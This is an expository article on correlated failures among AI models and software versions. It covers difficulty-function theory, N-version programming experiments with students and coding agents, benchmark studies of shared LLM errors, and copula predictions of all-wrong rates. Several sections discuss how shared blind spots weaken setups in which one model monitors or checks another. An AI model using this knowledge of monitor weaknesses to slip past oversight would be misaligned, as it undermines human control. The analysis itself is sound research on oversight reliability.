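# Whether independence of AI errors measured on benchmarks holds on unusual, adversarial and rare high-stakes inputs

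## What error independence means and why it depends on the inputs

Two AI models have independent errors when knowing that one failed on an input does not change the probability that the other failed on it too. Developers rely on errors being roughly independent whenever they use models to check one another, such as when one model reviews a program another wrote, when several models answer a question and the majority answer is used, or when one model monitors another and raises an alarm. If two models each fail on one input in a hundred and their errors are independent, both fail on one input in ten thousand. If they fail on exactly the same inputs, both fail on one in a hundred, and the second model provides no extra protection.

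The practice is older than language models. In the late 1970s software engineers began to build N-version programs, which Baudry and Monperrus describe in *The Multiple Facets of Software Diversity* (2014). Separate teams each write a program from the same requirements, and a vote decides among the outputs. Airbus used diverse software in its A320, A330 and A340 aircraft. Boeing decided against it for the 777 because keeping the teams apart would also restrict communication between software and system engineers, which helps prevent mistaken requirements. Both decisions appear in *Modelling software design diversity*, a review by Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) that is still the clearest account of the theory.

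Majority voting is easy to try with language models, but it can be less accurate than the best single model. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) compares 15 models on legal questions. On 98.4% of the questions, at least one model is correct, but a majority vote of all 15 is correct on only 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. The models that miss a question choose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

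Researchers usually measure such overlap on a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with known answers. Anyone who then relies on the models for unusual inputs, adversarial inputs (chosen or built to make a model fail) or rare and dangerous inputs assumes that the measurement still applies. Probability theory from the 1980s gives a precise reason why it may not.

### Measures of joint failure

A model's failure indicator is 1 if the model fails on a given input and 0 if it succeeds. Its failure rate is the average of this indicator over an input distribution, which is the set of probabilities with which different inputs arise in a test or in use. Suppose models A and B have failure rates *a* and *b* over the same distribution, and their joint failure rate, the probability that both fail on the same input, is *j*. Their errors are independent over that distribution when *j* = *ab*. For a pool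 of many models, the all-wrong rate, β, is the share of inputs on which every model fails.

The error correlation ρ is the ordinary Pearson correlation between the two failure indicators:

ρ = (*j* − *ab*) / √(*a*(1 − *a*) · *b*(1 − *b*))

The conditional failure rate, P(B fails | A fails), equals *j*/*a* and is often the more useful figure for someone who wants B to catch A's mistakes.

When both models have the same failure rate *a*, the definition rearranges to *j* = *a*² + ρ*a*(1 − *a*). If failures are rare, even a modest correlation raises the joint failure rate well above what independence would give. At a failure rate of 1% and a ρ of 0.1, the joint failure rate is about 0.11%, eleven times the 0.01% expected under independence.

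When two models have different failure rates, ρ can be low even if one is useless as a check on the other. Suppose A fails on 1% of inputs, B fails on 20%, and B fails whenever A does. B then catches none of A's errors, but ρ is only 0.20 because the gap between the failure rates limits how high it can be.

Some papers use "correlated errors" in a different sense. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) mainly measures how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong. This matters for voting, where two different wrong answers may cancel out. It does not measure how often both models fail, so a pair can score low on it while failing on all the same questions.

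### Why separately built models still fail together

Developing programs separately does not guarantee that they fail independently, although engineers long hoped it would. Eckhardt and Lee (1985) showed this in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, a NASA memorandum. They treated each program as a random draw from the population of all programs that programmers might write to one specification. For each input *x*, θ(*x*) is the proportion of that population that fails on *x*. Eckhardt and Lee called this the intensity of coincident errors, and later authors call it the difficulty function. For AI, it is the probability that a model drawn at random from a class of models fails on *x*.

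The derivation is short. Hold one input *x* fixed and draw two programs independently. Each fails with probability θ(*x*), so both fail with probability θ(*x*)². Now let the input vary too, according to the input distribution. The joint failure rate becomes the average of θ(*x*)² over inputs, E[θ²], while the failure rate of a single program is E[θ]. Independence would require a joint rate of (E[θ])². The difference between the average of a square and the square of an average is, by definition, the variance:

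E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

Because a variance cannot be negative, the joint failure rate exceeds the independent prediction unless every input that can occur is equally difficult. This holds even under the most generous assumption about the programmers, that on any given input one program's failure carries no information about the other's. The dependence comes entirely from not knowing which input will arrive. A failure of the first program is evidence that the input was hard, and a hard input is more likely to make the second program fail too.

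Eckhardt and Lee illustrated the argument with two coins. Under one condition, each coin lands tails with probability 0.4, and under another, with probability 0.6. If someone picks the condition at random and tosses both coins, each lands tails half the time, but both land tails with probability 0.26 instead of 0.25.

The gap is small there because 0.4 and 0.6 are close together. It is large when most inputs are easy and a few are hard, as is usual for a good system. Littlewood and colleagues give a toy example in which 99% of inputs cause no program to fail, and the other 1% fall into four types that cause between 10% and 70% of programs to fail. A random program fails on 0.58% of inputs, and two random programs both fail on 0.37%. If their failures were independent, both would fail on only 0.0034%, roughly a hundredth of that.

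Average difficulty therefore has little to do with whether errors are independent. A class of models has independent errors if exactly 30% of its members fail on every input, and its errors can be far from independent even if its members almost never fail. Eckhardt and Lee assumed a skewed difficulty distribution in which a single version fails on two in ten thousand inputs. A majority vote among five versions then reduced the failure rate about a hundredfold, whereas independence predicts a reduction of more than a hundred-thousandfold. On inputs where more than half of the population fails, adding voters makes failure more likely, because the majority is likely to be wrong.

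The argument also applies to a single language model that samples its answers at random. The model can fail on a question in one run and succeed in the next, so its copies already form a class with a difficulty function. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports a close example from questions that ask for rough numerical estimates. After the average error for the question and run is subtracted, the remaining errors of two teammates are almost uncorrelated (between −0.010 and +0.032). Across questions, though, the average errors of two different models correlate at 0.827, or about 0.6 to 0.7 with statistics that give less weight to extreme items. These correlations are between error sizes, not failure indicators, but the structure is the one that Eckhardt and Lee described.

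*Smart Alone, Blind Together* (Beaumaster and Schrater, 2026) explicitly applies the model to language models. If *n* copies err independently on a fixed item with probability *p*, the chance that all are wrong is *p*ⁿ averaged over items. In the paper's experiments, models read the opening rounds of Hanabi, a cooperative card game, and infer which of two hinting conventions each player follows. Where the transcript holds evidence about a player, the error rate falls from 32% for GPT-5.4-mini to 11% for Claude Opus 5.5. The chance that three copies all misread the player falls only from 16% to 9%, whereas it would fall from 3.4% to 0.15% if their errors were independent overall. The drop in the error rate comes more from errors on which copies disagree than from errors they share. The paper finds that shared difficulty explains most of the association between copies' errors, and that an additional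 component is specific to each model and grows with accuracy.

### Models of different kinds

Drawing both programs from one population is a pessimistic assumption if the point of a second model is that it differs from the first. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, let the two come from different populations, such as teams who must use different languages or test methods. Each population has its own difficulty function, θA and θB. The same steps give a joint failure rate of

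E[θAθB] = E[θA] · E[θB] + Cov(θA, θB)

The covariance replaces the variance, and it can be negative. If the inputs that are hard for class A tend to be easy for class B, the two programs fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent. Even if the covariance is positive, a mixed pair fails together less often than two programs from a single class, provided all the programs are equally reliable on average and the difficulty functions differ.

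Littlewood and colleagues saw no way to justify assuming a negative covariance in a real application, and the only negative case they cite comes from an experiment with deliberately planted errors, which they call contrived. *Exploring Resiliency to Natural Image Corruptions in Deep Learning using Design Diversity* (Rosales, Munoz and Paulitsch, 2023) applies the model to image classifiers and concludes that different difficulty functions will give negatively correlated failures. That conclusion is too strong, because two difficulty functions can differ on every input and still be positively correlated.

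The Hanabi data show the more ordinary result, in which mixing models helps somewhat but most of the shared difficulty remains. A team of different Claude models jointly misread a player 7.5% of the time, against 9.0% for copies of the most accurate model. Having different vendors is also weak evidence that models' errors are independent. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) points out that vendors train on overlapping public text, build on common base models and evaluate against the same test suites. It recommends measuring ρ directly and repeating the measurement whenever a model is updated.

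### The same two models on different inputs

Every average in these formulas is taken over the input distribution, so the covariance can change when the inputs change, even if the models do not. This is also true of two particular models whose behaviour on each input is fixed. Their joint failure rate is *ab* plus the covariance of their failure indicators, and both terms depend on how often each input occurs. The reasons for measuring again after a model update therefore apply equally to a change of use.

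The distribution that matters is a program's operational profile, which *Quantifying Software Validation* (Musa and Ackerman, 1989) defines as the program's inputs and their relative frequencies in use. The paper's procedure for measuring reliability starts by selecting test cases in proportion to those frequencies. It also allows testers to avoid repetitive cases so that they find faults sooner, and in its worked example the failure rate in use is then half the rate in testing. A benchmark also selects inputs out of proportion to their frequencies in use, usually with no known factor for converting its error rate to the rate in use. Distribution shift is a difference between the inputs used to train or test a model and those it later receives.

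A profile with only two kinds of input is enough to show the effect. Suppose two models each fail on 5% of ordinary inputs and on 80% of a rare kind, and suppose that within each kind their errors are fully independent. Only the share of the rare kind varies:

| Share of rare inputs | Each model fails | Both fail | Both fail, if independent | ρ | P(B fails \| A fails) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 5.1% | 0.31% | 0.26% | 0.012 | 6.2% |
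| 1% | 5.8% | 0.89% | 0.33% | 0.10 | 15% |
| 10% | 12.5% | 6.6% | 1.6% | 0.46 | 53% |
| 100% | 80% | 64% | 64% | 0 | 80% |

For the top row, the joint rate is 0.999 × 0.05² + 0.001 × 0.8², or 0.31%. The product of the individual rates is 0.26%, and dividing the difference by 0.048 (the variance of each failure indicator) gives a ρ of about 0.012. A researcher with a benchmark drawn from this distribution would correctly report that the two models have almost independent errors. If the rare share rises to 10%, the same two models have a ρ of about 0.46. Each model's failure rate rises about two and a half times, but the joint rate rises more than twentyfold, which no conversion factor for single failure rates would have predicted.

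The bottom row, which covers only rare inputs, is the easiest to misread. Its ρ is zero because every rare input is equally hard, yet the two models fail together on 64% of them. A low correlation means only that the joint failure rate is close to what the individual rates imply, so the joint rate is still high when both individual rates are high.

Littlewood and colleagues extend the example to real inputs, which do not fall into two uniform kinds. For any division of inputs into kinds, the joint failure rate is the product *ab* plus two covariance terms. The first measures how the models' failure rates vary together from kind to kind, and the second is the average covariance within the kinds. The example sets the second term to zero, but in practice they expect it to be positive also, since inputs of one kind tend to pose similar problems to both designers. Multiplying the two failure rates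 within each kind and averaging the products, weighted by how common each kind is, would then underestimate the joint failure rate. They suggest that a regulator treat this estimate as the lowest joint failure rate anyone may claim.

Much current work still summarises dependence with correlation coefficients. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) reduces the shared failures of a group of agents to one parameter, ρ, which makes the mathematics tractable. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) uses a matrix of correlations between pairs of models and assumes that hidden, normally distributed factors produce the joint errors. Eckhardt and Lee doubted as early as 1985 that a single coefficient could capture a dependence that varies with the input. A coefficient may describe dependence well enough on one input distribution. The table gives four values of the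 coefficient for one pair of models.

### What small counts can support

Joint failures of good models are rare, so estimates of their frequency are often based on only a few events. Suppose a 1,000-question benchmark, drawn from the distribution in the top row of the table, yields three joint failures, an estimated rate of 0.3%. The usual margin of error, based on the bell curve, gives a range from slightly below zero to 0.64%, but a failure rate cannot be negative.

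The exact or Clopper–Pearson interval avoids this by using the binomial distribution, which gives the probability of each possible count. Its upper end is the failure rate at which three or fewer failures would occur only 2.5% of the time, and its lower end is the rate at which three or more would occur only 2.5% of the time. Here the 95% interval runs from about 0.06% to 0.87%, which includes the 0.26% predicted under independence, the true rate of 0.31%, and rates more than twice as high as either. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) reports intervals of this type for its all-wrong rates. For 16 events in 480 questions, a rate of 3.3%, the interval runs from 1.9% to 5.4%. For 6 in 200, a rate of 3.0%, it is wider, from 1.1% to 6.4%.

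A test with no joint failures still supports an upper bound on the joint failure rate. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failure in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives a one-sided 95% upper bound of *p* ≈ −ln(0.05)/*n* ≈ 3/*n*, known as the rule of three. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic, 2021) derives it for automated driving, where the tolerable failure rates are so low that the required *n* is very large. At 99% confidence the numerator rises to about 4.6, which is why Littlewood and colleagues ask for some 4,600 failure-free demands before anyone claims a failure rate below one in a thousand.

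The bound applies only to the distribution that supplied the trials, and near-duplicate questions do not count as independent trials. It also limits only the average rate of joint failure. Three thousand questions without a joint failure support a ceiling of 0.1%, which two models could meet even if they always failed together on a kind of input that makes up one in a thousand. Bounding the joint failure rate on that kind of input at 1% takes about 300 examples of it, and finding them by random sampling would take about 300,000 inputs. Rare-event estimation methods try to improve on random sampling when it would seldom produce the event.

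### Two expectations

Theory doesn't determine how dependent the errors of a given pair of models will be away from the benchmark, because nobody knows the models' difficulty functions there. One view is that the dependence measured on the benchmark will hold on other inputs, because the models' differences in architecture, training data and method don't change with the input. On this view, a pair that fails on different questions across a broad benchmark should also fail on different inputs elsewhere, though each model may fail more often.

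The rival expectation is that shared blind spots cause most errors on inputs that benchmarks barely cover. Developers fix the failures their tests reveal, and many use the same tests, so the failures that remain may well be the same for everyone. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* studies an older form of this concern, in which debugging makes each version of a program more reliable but possibly makes the versions less diverse. Overlapping training text also makes shared failures more likely, because a situation that is scarce in public text is scarce for every model trained on that text. If this expectation is right, θA and θB both rise on the same neglected inputs, and the covariance grows as those inputs become more common. The extreme case is a common-mode failure, in which several models fail at once from a single cause.

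If two models each fail on 5% of one set of inputs and 40% of a harder set, their joint failure rate rises from 0.25% to 16% even if their errors are independent, so a rise in the joint rate is not by itself evidence for the blind-spot view. A low ρ on hard inputs is not evidence for the other view either, as the bottom row of the table shows, and ρ is undefined if either model fails on every input. To distinguish the two views, an experimenter has to run the same models on both sets of inputs and report each model's own failure rate beside the joint rate.

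## Program versions tested on a million random inputs

In the best-known experiment on failure independence, Knight and Leveson had 27 students each write a program from the same specification (*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, 1986). The students, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California at Irvine, were told not to discuss it with each other. Each program had to read simulated radar reflections, check fifteen mostly geometric conditions and decide whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each run produced 241 true-or-false values. A program failed on an input if it crashed or if any of those values differed from the output of a reference program, which had already run on several million test cases.

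The students debugged their programs with fifteen worked examples and any tests of their own. Each program then had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson drew a new set for every program, because a common set might have removed the same faults from all of them. Finally they ran all 27 programs on the same million random inputs.

Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of inputs. But at least two programs failed on each of 1,255 inputs, and eight failed on two of those. If failures were independent, there would be about 127 such inputs, according to a calculation in The Shape of Code's blog post *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026). Knight and Leveson reported a z-statistic of 100.51, which is the number of standard deviations between the observed and expected counts. A value above 2.33 was enough to reject independence at the 99% level.

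Their table of shared failures shows that version 7, from Virginia, failed on 71 inputs, and that versions 12 and 14, both from Irvine, failed on all 71 of them. If versions 7 and 12 had failed independently, they would have shared 0.03 failures on average. A majority vote among the three would have been wrong every time version 7 was. Even so, the error correlation ρ between versions 7 and 12 is only about 0.41, because version 12 failed 427 times in all.

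About half of the 45 faults that Knight and Leveson found involved more than one program. One shared fault was in the test for whether three points lie on a straight line. They do if the angle at the middle point is 180 degrees or if the angle at an end point is zero, and more than one student forgot the first case. That omission caused 231 failures in one program and 37 in another, and the first program also failed on all 37 of those inputs. Other programs failed on the same inputs because of mistakes that looked unrelated, sometimes in different parts of the code. The Eckhardt–Lee model predicts such shared failures, since it assumes only that some inputs are harder than others.

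### The critics

Algirdas Avizienis, who had proposed N-version programming with Liming Chen, objected to the experiment, as did several of his former students. They called the programming casual, the problem small and the 200 tests inadequate, and they argued that a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults before the programs were accepted. Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, nearly five years after their first paper. They said the 200 tests were an entry check for the experiment, in addition to the student programmers' own testing. They also pointed out that the critics had never tested their own programs for statistical independence.

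The strongest evidence in the reply is a replication by a NASA-led group that included one of the critics. The group ran 20 programs from four universities on 921,000 inputs. It used a development method close to the one the critics recommended, and it also found that failures were not independent. The critics' objection to the programs' small size is harder to dismiss. The 1986 programs were at most about a thousand lines long, and Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion to the one problem they had studied.

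### The same specification given to coding agents

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment in June 2026 with coding agents in place of the students (*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, 2026). A coding agent is a language model working inside a harness, the software that lets it write, run and correct code. Ron and colleagues used 23 models in five harnesses and asked each for one program each in Pascal, Python and Rust, making 69 attempts. The agents received the original specification and fifteen examples. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests. Twelve of the other 21 produced no usable program and five crashed immediately, so the tests caught wrong answers in only four.

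| | Students, 1986 | Coding agents, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Versions admitted | 27 | 48 |
| Versions with no failures in a million inputs | 6 | 27 |
| Failures of the worst version | 9,656 | 10,469 |
| Failures of all versions added together | 18,962 | about 18,600 |
| Inputs on which at least two versions failed | 1,255 | 429 |
| Expected number under independence | about 127 | 115.36 |
| z | 100.51 | 29.20 |

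The typical agent wrote a better program than the typical student. The median version failed 97 times in 1986 and not at all in 2026. It is less clear that the agents' errors were more independent. There were 3.7 times as many coincident failures as expected if failures were independent, compared with almost ten times as many in 1986, but the expected count comes mostly from the worst version, which contributes about 85 of the 115. When Ron and colleagues analysed each language separately, they found the same 419 coincident inputs in all three, and the excess over independence ranged from 17 times in Python to 155 times in Pascal.

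Those 419 inputs come from a single group of versions. Ron and colleagues calculated ρ for every pair among the 21 versions that failed at least once. It is exactly 1 in 121 of the 210 pairs, so both versions in each of those pairs failed on the same inputs. The only grouping of 21 versions that gives 121 such pairs is sixteen versions with identical failures plus one separate pair. The counts by language imply that the sixteen are four Pascal, four Python and eight Rust programs.

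Most of the shared failures arise in conditions 9 and 14 of the specification, which test whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. The correct method uses the smallest circle that encloses the points. Many agents instead computed the circle that passes through all three, which is larger whenever the triangle has an obtuse angle, so they rejected points that do fit. Conditions 3 and 10 caused a smaller problem because the specification doesn't define how to measure an angle, and two methods that are equivalent in exact arithmetic give different answers in borderline cases when the program rounds.

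Ron and colleagues conclude that most of the errors came from weaknesses in the specification. Their fault analysis supports this for conditions 3 and 10, where a clearer specification might have prevented the errors, but not for the circles, where they class the mistake as an implementation error. Several models got the geometry of the circles wrong even though the requirement was clear, a mistake much like the forgotten 180-degree case in 1986.

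Using different languages or agents reduced the overlap in failures only a little. Among pairs of failing versions, 55% of those in different languages failed on identical inputs, compared with 63% of those in the same language. The figure was also 55% for pairs from different agents, compared with 65% for pairs from the same agent. Pairs from different agents more often had no positive correlation (32%, against 12% for pairs from the same agent). The eleven admitted versions from OpenAI's Codex never failed, so in this experiment choosing the right agent helped more than mixing agents.

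### Why short tests miss shared failures

A version that fails on 400 of a million inputs has about a 92% chance of passing 200 random tests (0.9996^200 ≈ 0.92). Even the worst program in the 1986 experiment, which failed on almost 1% of inputs, had about a one in seven chance of passing all 200.

Even a larger test can easily miss shared failures. A random set of 1,000 inputs contains none of the 429 coincident cases about 65% of the time. From the rule of three, an engineer who saw none could conclude only that such cases make up less than 0.3% of inputs, which is seven times the true share. A test would need about 7,000 inputs to have a 95% chance of including at least one, and one case is far too few to estimate a rate.

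Using the same short test for every version makes this worse. The sixteen versions with identical failures would all pass or all fail a common set of 200 tests, and there is a 92% chance that all would pass. Sixteen passes would then provide no more evidence than one, even though they would look like strong evidence.

### What voting gained

Voting improved reliability despite the shared faults. Ron and colleagues formed all 17,296 possible groups of three from the 48 versions and counted a group as failing on an input when at least two of its members failed. The mean number of failures fell from 387.44 for a single version to 130.99 for a group of three. No group failed more than 419 times, and 11,844 (68%) never failed. Voting helped the 1986 programs more, reducing their average failure rate from 0.0007 for single versions to 0.00004 for groups of three. Hatton had already argued in *N-version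 design versus one good version* (1997) that several versions are more reliable than one good one, and worth the cost in the long run.

But the fall in the mean overstates the benefit of voting. One version failed 10,469 times, which is more than half of the failures across all 48. Without it, the mean for single versions is about 173, not far above the figure for groups of three. Voting protects a user who doesn't know which version is bad, but testing on a few thousand inputs would probably have exposed that version. Also, 56% of single versions never failed, so a random group of three is only moderately more likely to be free of failures than a random single version.

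If the versions had failed independently at the same individual rates, the average group of three would have failed about 0.3 times in a million inputs instead of 131. The actual figure is higher because any group with two of the sixteen matching versions fails on all 419 inputs where those versions fail, whatever the third member does.

### Random inputs and real use

Ron and colleagues drew their inputs uniformly from the permitted range. Real radar does not return points scattered at random, so this is not an operational profile. These versions had 419 shared failures in a million under uniform sampling, but the number could be much lower or much higher in use. For example, an object flying almost straight would produce many long, flat triangles, for which the two circles differ most, so the sixteen versions might routinely fail together.

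The 1986 inputs seem more realistic, since Knight and Leveson say in their reply that the inputs followed what Boeing engineers considered a realistic operational profile. But the original paper describes each input as an "unusual" event, such as a new object entering the radar's view. Most of the time the echoes hardly change from one scan to the next. If an unusual event happens every ten minutes, a million of them correspond to about twenty years of operation.

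The programs' failures appear much more dependent when we count every second instead of only unusual events. Suppose the programs never fail on the routine seconds. Each program's failure rate per second is then 600 times lower than its rate per unusual event. There are still 1,255 joint failures over the twenty years, but the number expected under independence drops from 127 to about 0.2, so the excess rises from tenfold to about six-thousandfold. The conditional failure rate stays the same, so it is safer to apply to another setting if only the number of easy inputs changes, but not if the mix of hard inputs changes.

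Nagel, Scholz and Skrivan (1984), in *Software Reliability*, changed the input distribution for two programs that calculate the paths of satellites over the Earth. Their earlier runs had drawn locations uniformly over the globe, and the new ones favoured latitudes near the equator. Most of the known faults reappeared, but one fault in the first program never appeared in fifty new runs. This could be chance, since the runs were short, or it may be that only certain inputs can trigger the fault.

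### A second test with ordinary and edge cases

Testing a single specification can't show whether the result is peculiar to missile geometry, however many inputs are used. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) tested programs that twelve models wrote for 224 programming-contest problems. Each model wrote in five languages and under three styles of prompt. Most of the models, including GPT-4.1-mini and Claude 4.5 Haiku, are small or a generation old. Nogueira and colleagues also left out problems that nearly every program solved or nearly every program failed, so the failure rates they report are a poor guide to ordinary programming work.

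Majority votes among three programs achieved 43% of the improvement expected if the programs' errors were independent, and votes among five achieved 44%. When all the programs came from one model, the figures were 27% and 24%. Mixing languages helped less than mixing models, and changing the prompt made almost no difference. No combination was more reliable than the best single model. GPT-OSS alone reached a reliability of 0.98, and the strongest pair, GPT-OSS with GPT-4.1-mini, reached 0.97.

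The study also separates ordinary tests from edge cases, such as the largest permitted input. This is close to the comparison needed to decide between the two expectations about unusual inputs. For each pair of programs, Nogueira and colleagues calculated how many standard deviations the number of shared failures was above the number expected under independence. The average was 2.04 on ordinary tests and 3.39 on edge cases. They conclude that failures become more aligned under challenging conditions.

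Most of that difference comes from the number of tests. The score equals ρ√(n − 1), where n is the number of tests, so it grows with n even if the correlation ρ stays the same. Each problem had ten ordinary tests, which caps the score at 3, and about 20.6 edge cases on average. Dividing the scores by √(n − 1) gives a ρ of roughly 0.68 on ordinary inputs and 0.77 on edge cases. These values are approximate because the number of edge cases varied between problems, but they suggest a much smaller rise than the original scores.

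Even the ordinary figure is very high, partly because the comparison covers only programs that failed at least one test. Manual inspection of about 650 faulty programs suggests that they share causes of failure that the correlations don't fully capture. On one problem, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most of them made the same mistake of relying on totals, such as the size of a grid, and ignoring how the values were arranged on it. Two such programs can fail different tests in a small set and still share a weakness that other inputs would expose in both.

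## Benchmark questions that every language model gets wrong

Public leaderboards store many language models' answers to the same questions, so researchers can compare the errors of hundreds of models without running them. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, by Kim and colleagues, uses the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions on a HuggingFace leaderboard, and of 71 models to 14,042 questions on Stanford's Helm leaderboard. When two models both answered a Helm question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average. Each Helm question has three wrong options, so models choosing among them at random would agree a third of the time. On HuggingFace, where most questions have ten options, the average was 42%, compared with 12.7% by chance.

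Models from the same company or with the same base architecture agreed more often. More accurate models also agreed more often, even after Kim and colleagues allowed for company and architecture. On Helm, sharing a company added about 2 percentage points to a pair's agreement, while a standard increase in either model's accuracy added about 5. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 have no publicly stated connection, but both were wrong on about 22% of questions and gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of those.

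*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found a similar trend with a measure that adjusts for accuracy. The adjustment matters because two independent models that are each 90% accurate are both right on 81% of questions, so they agree at least that often. The measure takes the probability that two models give the same answer, subtracts the agreement expected from independent models of the same accuracy, and divides by the largest possible value of that difference. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. Similarity rose with accuracy on both benchmarks. Similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions, so they doubt that difficulty explains the trend.

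Both studies mainly compare models two at a time, but someone who relies on a pool of models also needs to know how often they all fail together. Kim and colleagues measured something close to this in a hiring simulation, in which 20 firms each interviewed the top quarter of the same applicants. If the firms ranked applicants at random, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Some of those applicants may have deserved 20 rejections, so the 20% doesn't measure how often every model is wrong, but it is far higher than independent rankings would produce.

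### Seventeen problems that 67 models missed

In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Josef Chen measured the all-wrong rate (β) directly. The main test was MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems whose written answers a program checks against an answer key. All 67 models attempted 330 of the problems, and they all got the same 17 wrong. β was therefore 5.2%, with an exact 95% interval from 3.0% to 8.1%.

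Every model gets these 17 problems wrong, which limits what combining the models can achieve. A majority vote always returns an answer that some model gave, as does a router, a program that sends each question to the model most likely to get it right. Both therefore fail on these 17 problems and can score at most 94.8% on the full set. The best single model scored 83.6%.

The rate also depends on which models are in the pool. Adding a model can only lower β or leave it unchanged. Chen left out the model variants that reason at length before answering, and a pool that included them might well have missed fewer than 17.

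Chen found questions that every model got wrong on two other tests with written answers. The same 67 models all missed 13 of 298 harder mathematics problems, and 18 models all failed 5 of 63 programming problems. The paper's main question is whether anyone could have predicted these rates from the pairwise correlations that researchers usually report.

### Why pairs do not determine the whole

Pairwise figures cannot determine an all-wrong rate, even when they are exact. Suppose three models each fail on 100 of 1,000 questions, and each pair fails together on 20. The error correlation ρ is then (0.02 − 0.01)/0.09, or 0.11, for every pair. At least two very different sets of results fit this description:

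| Number of questions on which | First case | Second case |
|---|---|---|
| all three models fail | 0 | 20 |
| exactly two fail | 60 | 0 |
| exactly one fails | 180 | 240 |
| none fails | 760 | 740 |

If all three models get *t* questions wrong, each pair has 20 − *t* questions that only those two get wrong, and each model has 60 + *t* that it alone gets wrong. None of these counts is negative for any *t* from 0 to 20, so the share of questions that all three get wrong can be anywhere from 0% to 2%.

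In a more extreme example from Chen's proof, three models each fail on half of all questions and each pair fails together on a quarter, so the failures of any two models are exactly independent. All three could still fail together on a quarter of questions or on none, whereas full independence would give one eighth.

Which case is worse depends on how someone uses the models. If three monitors watch for danger and one alarm is enough, only the questions that all three get wrong matter, and the second case is worse. A majority vote fails when two models give the same wrong answer, which could happen on as many as 60 questions in the first case but only 20 in the second. A pool with a lower all-wrong rate can therefore be the worse choice for voting.

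### Predicting the all-wrong rate with a copula

Anyone who predicts β from pairs therefore has to add an assumption. Chen used a Gaussian copula, a standard tool that banks have used to estimate how many loans will default together. In its simplest form it works as follows:

1. Give each model a hidden score on each question, drawn from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The model fails if its score is below a threshold chosen to match its failure rate. For a failure rate of 10%, the threshold is −1.28.
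2. Make the scores correlated. Each score is √*r* · *Z* + √(1 − *r*) · *ε*, where *Z* is one random number per question that all models share, *ε* is a separate random number for each model, and *r* is the correlation between any two scores.
3. Choose *r* so that pairs of models fail together as often as the real pairs did.
4. For a fixed *Z*, the models fail independently, each with a probability *p*(*Z*), so all *m* of them fail with probability *p*(*Z*)^*m*. The average of this over *Z* is the predicted β.

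This is the Eckhardt–Lee model with a bell curve added to set how many questions there are of each difficulty, where a question's difficulty is the probability *p*(*Z*). The three-model example requires an *r* of about 0.27, and the copula then predicts that all three models fail on about 6 questions in 1,000. The pairwise figures are consistent with anything from 0 to 20, so the figure of 6 comes entirely from the bell curve.

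For the 67 models on MATH-500, the average *r* was 0.78 and the predicted β was 2.1%, or about 7 problems rather than the 17 observed. Giving each of the 2,211 pairs of models its own correlation raised Chen's prediction only to 2.3%. Bell-curve scores could not have exactly the correlations he estimated, so he used the nearest possible set of correlations. This lowered the average to 0.74 and probably lowered the prediction slightly. The Clayton copula, a formula that allows extreme results to cluster more, gave 2.6%. The observed rate was about 2.5 times the simplest prediction, with a 90% interval from 1.7 to 3.4 times.

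An earlier version of the analysis found a 32-fold gap because its third step mistakenly used the ordinary error correlation ρ, which was 0.53, in place of *r*. This gave a predicted β of only 0.16%. The value needed was *r*, the correlation between the hidden scores, which statisticians call the tetrachoric correlation. It is larger than ρ because ρ is calculated from failure indicators, and reducing a score to pass or fail discards information.

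Comparing how often the copula predicts that pairs of models fail together with how often they actually do reveals the mistake. In the three-model example, ρ is 0.11 and *r* is 0.27. A copula that uses 0.11 for *r* predicts that each pair fails together on 1.4% of questions, but the actual rate is 2%. A copula that doesn't reproduce the pairwise rate it was fitted to can't be relied on to predict how often the whole pool fails together. On the programming problems, using the correct *r* reduced the gap from 17-fold to 3.1-fold.

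### Why the gap grows with the number of models

A copula fitted to pairs is right about pairs by construction, and its errors appear as the pool grows. Suppose that 5% of questions defeat every model, and that on all other questions each model fails independently 10% of the time. Fitting the simplest copula to the individual and pairwise failure rates gives these predictions:

| Models in the pool | True β | β predicted by the copula |
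|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.95% | 5.95% |
| 3 | 5.1% | 3.4% |
| 10 | 5.0% | 0.6% |
| 67 | 5.0% | 0.04% |

The true rate at which all models fail together never falls below 5%, because no additional model can answer the questions in that 5%. The copula assumes that each model has some chance of answering every question correctly, so the rate it predicts falls with each added model and gets close to zero when the pool is large enough.

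The difficulty function θ gives the same result more generally. Pairwise failure rates depend on the average of θ², but β for 67 similar models is the average of θ⁶⁷. A question that 95% of models get wrong adds almost nothing to that average, since 0.95⁶⁷ is about 0.03, so β depends almost entirely on questions that practically every model gets wrong. Pairwise data contain very little information about how many such questions there are.

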